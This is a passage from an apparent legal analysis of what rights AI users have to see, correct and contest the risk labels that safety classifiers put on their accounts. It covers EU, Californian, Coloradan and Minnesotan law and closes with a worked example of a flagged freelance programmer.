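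From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess the risks its service poses to society, reduce them and submit to independent audits. It must repeat the assessment every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks, according to Slaughter and May (2026). The risks include harm to fundamental rights, so an assessment could reasonably examine whether safety classifiers wrongly restrict some groups more often than others.

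Approved researchers will also be able to request data about such risks, which they might use to investigate whether ChatGPT flags harmless messages more often in some languages. But OpenAI could object that the designation concerns search, while many labels come from ordinary chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to assess anyway, but this question remains unsettled.

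The recruiter whose account OpenAI closed does not gain a right to appeal from the designation, because the DSA's complaint and settlement rules apply to platforms, not search engines. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), written before the designation, argued that ChatGPT's search function is also a host because it stores users' feedback. If a court agreed, users might get statements of reasons, but to use the appeal procedure they would still need to show that ChatGPT was a platform.

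### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, which the Act lists in areas such as education, employment, credit, public benefits and policing. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right doesn't cover decisions based on risk labels from systems that aren't on the list.

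The Act's list doesn't include access to a chatbot. It includes systems that recognise emotions, but only if they use biometric data, such as a face or voice, so a classifier that looks for distress in typed messages falls outside that entry. A label would come closer to the Act's scope if a school used it in a decision about education, such as whether to admit a student.

The EU amended the Act in 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the amendments keep the law's main provisions and risk-based approach. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The amendments postpone the main requirements for the listed high-risk systems until December 2027, so even people in the areas the Act covers may have to wait for its full protection.

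### California's access right and its security exception

California's privacy law gives residents rights to see and correct the personal information that larger businesses hold about them. Its definition of personal information includes inferences about someone's characteristics, behaviour and psychological tendencies. In 2022, the state's attorney general advised that businesses must disclose such inferences on request, even if they produced them internally, and a risk label seems to be an inference of this kind.

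However, the law excludes "data generated to help ensure security and integrity" from the copy a business must provide. Security and integrity include resisting malicious or illegal acts and protecting people's physical safety. An AI company could use this exception for almost any hacking or biology label, and perhaps for notes about suicide. Users would then find it hard to use their right to correct information, because they wouldn't know how they had been labelled.

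When a business refuses to correct health information, California's rules let the person add a statement of up to 250 words to the record. If the novelist found out about her safety summary, she could still use such a statement to explain that the suicidal narrator is fictional.

California has separate rules for automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027. People will be able to learn how the technology works and, in many cases, opt out of it or appeal to a human. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare, so they don't apply to most decisions about who may use a chatbot. They also let businesses withhold information that would weaken their defences against security incidents or illegal acts.

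### Colorado, Minnesota and the chatbot bills

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, lets people correct false information and request a human review after an automated decision goes against them. The business must explain the decision within 30 days, but it has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

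The Act would do almost nothing for a labelled AI user. It covers seven areas, including jobs, housing, insurance and healthcare, and expressly excludes content moderation and activities related to cybersecurity technology. Its right of correction doesn't apply to "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". A business can also withhold an explanation that would compromise a legally required security programme.

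Users can't sue under the Act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for enforcement in the first year, assuming it would take less than half of one employee's time. The law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

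Minnesota's privacy law, in force since July 2025, has a better model for contesting predictions. People can question the result of automated profiling and learn the reason for it and, where feasible, what they could do to get a different result. If the decision relied on inaccurate data, they can have the data corrected and the decision reconsidered. This is close to the procedure the novelist needs. But the right applies only to important decisions, such as decisions about credit, housing, healthcare or access to "essential goods or services". A user would have to persuade the authorities that an AI assistant is essential. The law also has an exception for preventing security incidents and illegal activity.

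*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model bill, written by American advocates, that states could adopt. It would stop companies from classifying users' personalities or behaviour unless a user's request makes this necessary, but the ban doesn't apply when a company processes conversations "for purposes of user safety". Even a bill written to limit profiling therefore leaves room for vulnerability labels, and it contains no procedure for disputing them.

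The model bill lets users download their own chat logs at any time, and forbids companies from giving them worse service for doing so. It defines a chat log to include any "record of the input data or outputs". The novelist might argue that a safety summary is such a record, because it describes what she typed. OpenAI would probably reply that the summary is a judgement about the conversation rather than a record of it. Legislators could settle this by adding a few words to the definition.

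### One freelancer and a three-week label

Suppose a freelance programmer asks Codex to summarise a client's security report that contains examples of malicious code. OpenAI's classifier flags her account, and no employee reviews the label. She can't use the strongest models for three weeks, which costs her $600 in lost work.

Her rights depend on where she lives.

| Place and law | Does it cover the label? | What she could demand | OpenAI's likely defence |
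|---|---|---|---|
| France: GDPR | Yes for access; arguably for human review | A copy, correction of false facts and possibly a review | Crime prevention, trade secrets, no significant effect |
| France: DSA | Perhaps, if Codex is a host | A statement of reasons | Codex isn't a host, or she broke no rule |
| France: AI Act | No | Nothing | Codex access isn't a listed use |
| California: privacy law | Yes, as an inference | Correction, but probably not a copy | Security and integrity |
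| Colorado: 2026 Act | No | Nothing | Outside the seven areas, and a cybersecurity activity |

Living in Minnesota probably wouldn't help her either, because its privacy law excludes people acting in a commercial or employment context.

In France, she should send OpenAI one request that asks for the label and the messages behind it, explains that the code came from her client's report, and demands a human review. To show that the label affects her significantly, she could point out that it has cut off much of her income for three weeks. The Amsterdam rulings on Uber support her if OpenAI replies that an employee glanced at the classifier's result and approved it.

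If OpenAI claims that answering her would help attackers, she can complain to the French data-protection authority, which would probably work with its Irish counterpart because OpenAI's EU subsidiary is in Dublin. The authority could examine the evidence without showing her the classifier. She might learn only that the client's report triggered the label, but that would be enough for her to respond.

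The law's main weakness here is that it is slow. OpenAI has a month to respond, so it could meet the deadline and still reply a week after the label had expired. She could ask a court for an urgent order, but a lawyer would probably cost more than the $600 she wants to save. She could also claim the money afterwards, but she would have to show that OpenAI had broken the GDPR and that this had caused her loss, not just that the flag was mistaken.

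Her request would be more useful if OpenAI kept the flag after restoring her access. She could then ask OpenAI to correct the record so that the client's code didn't count against her the next time a classifier checked her account.
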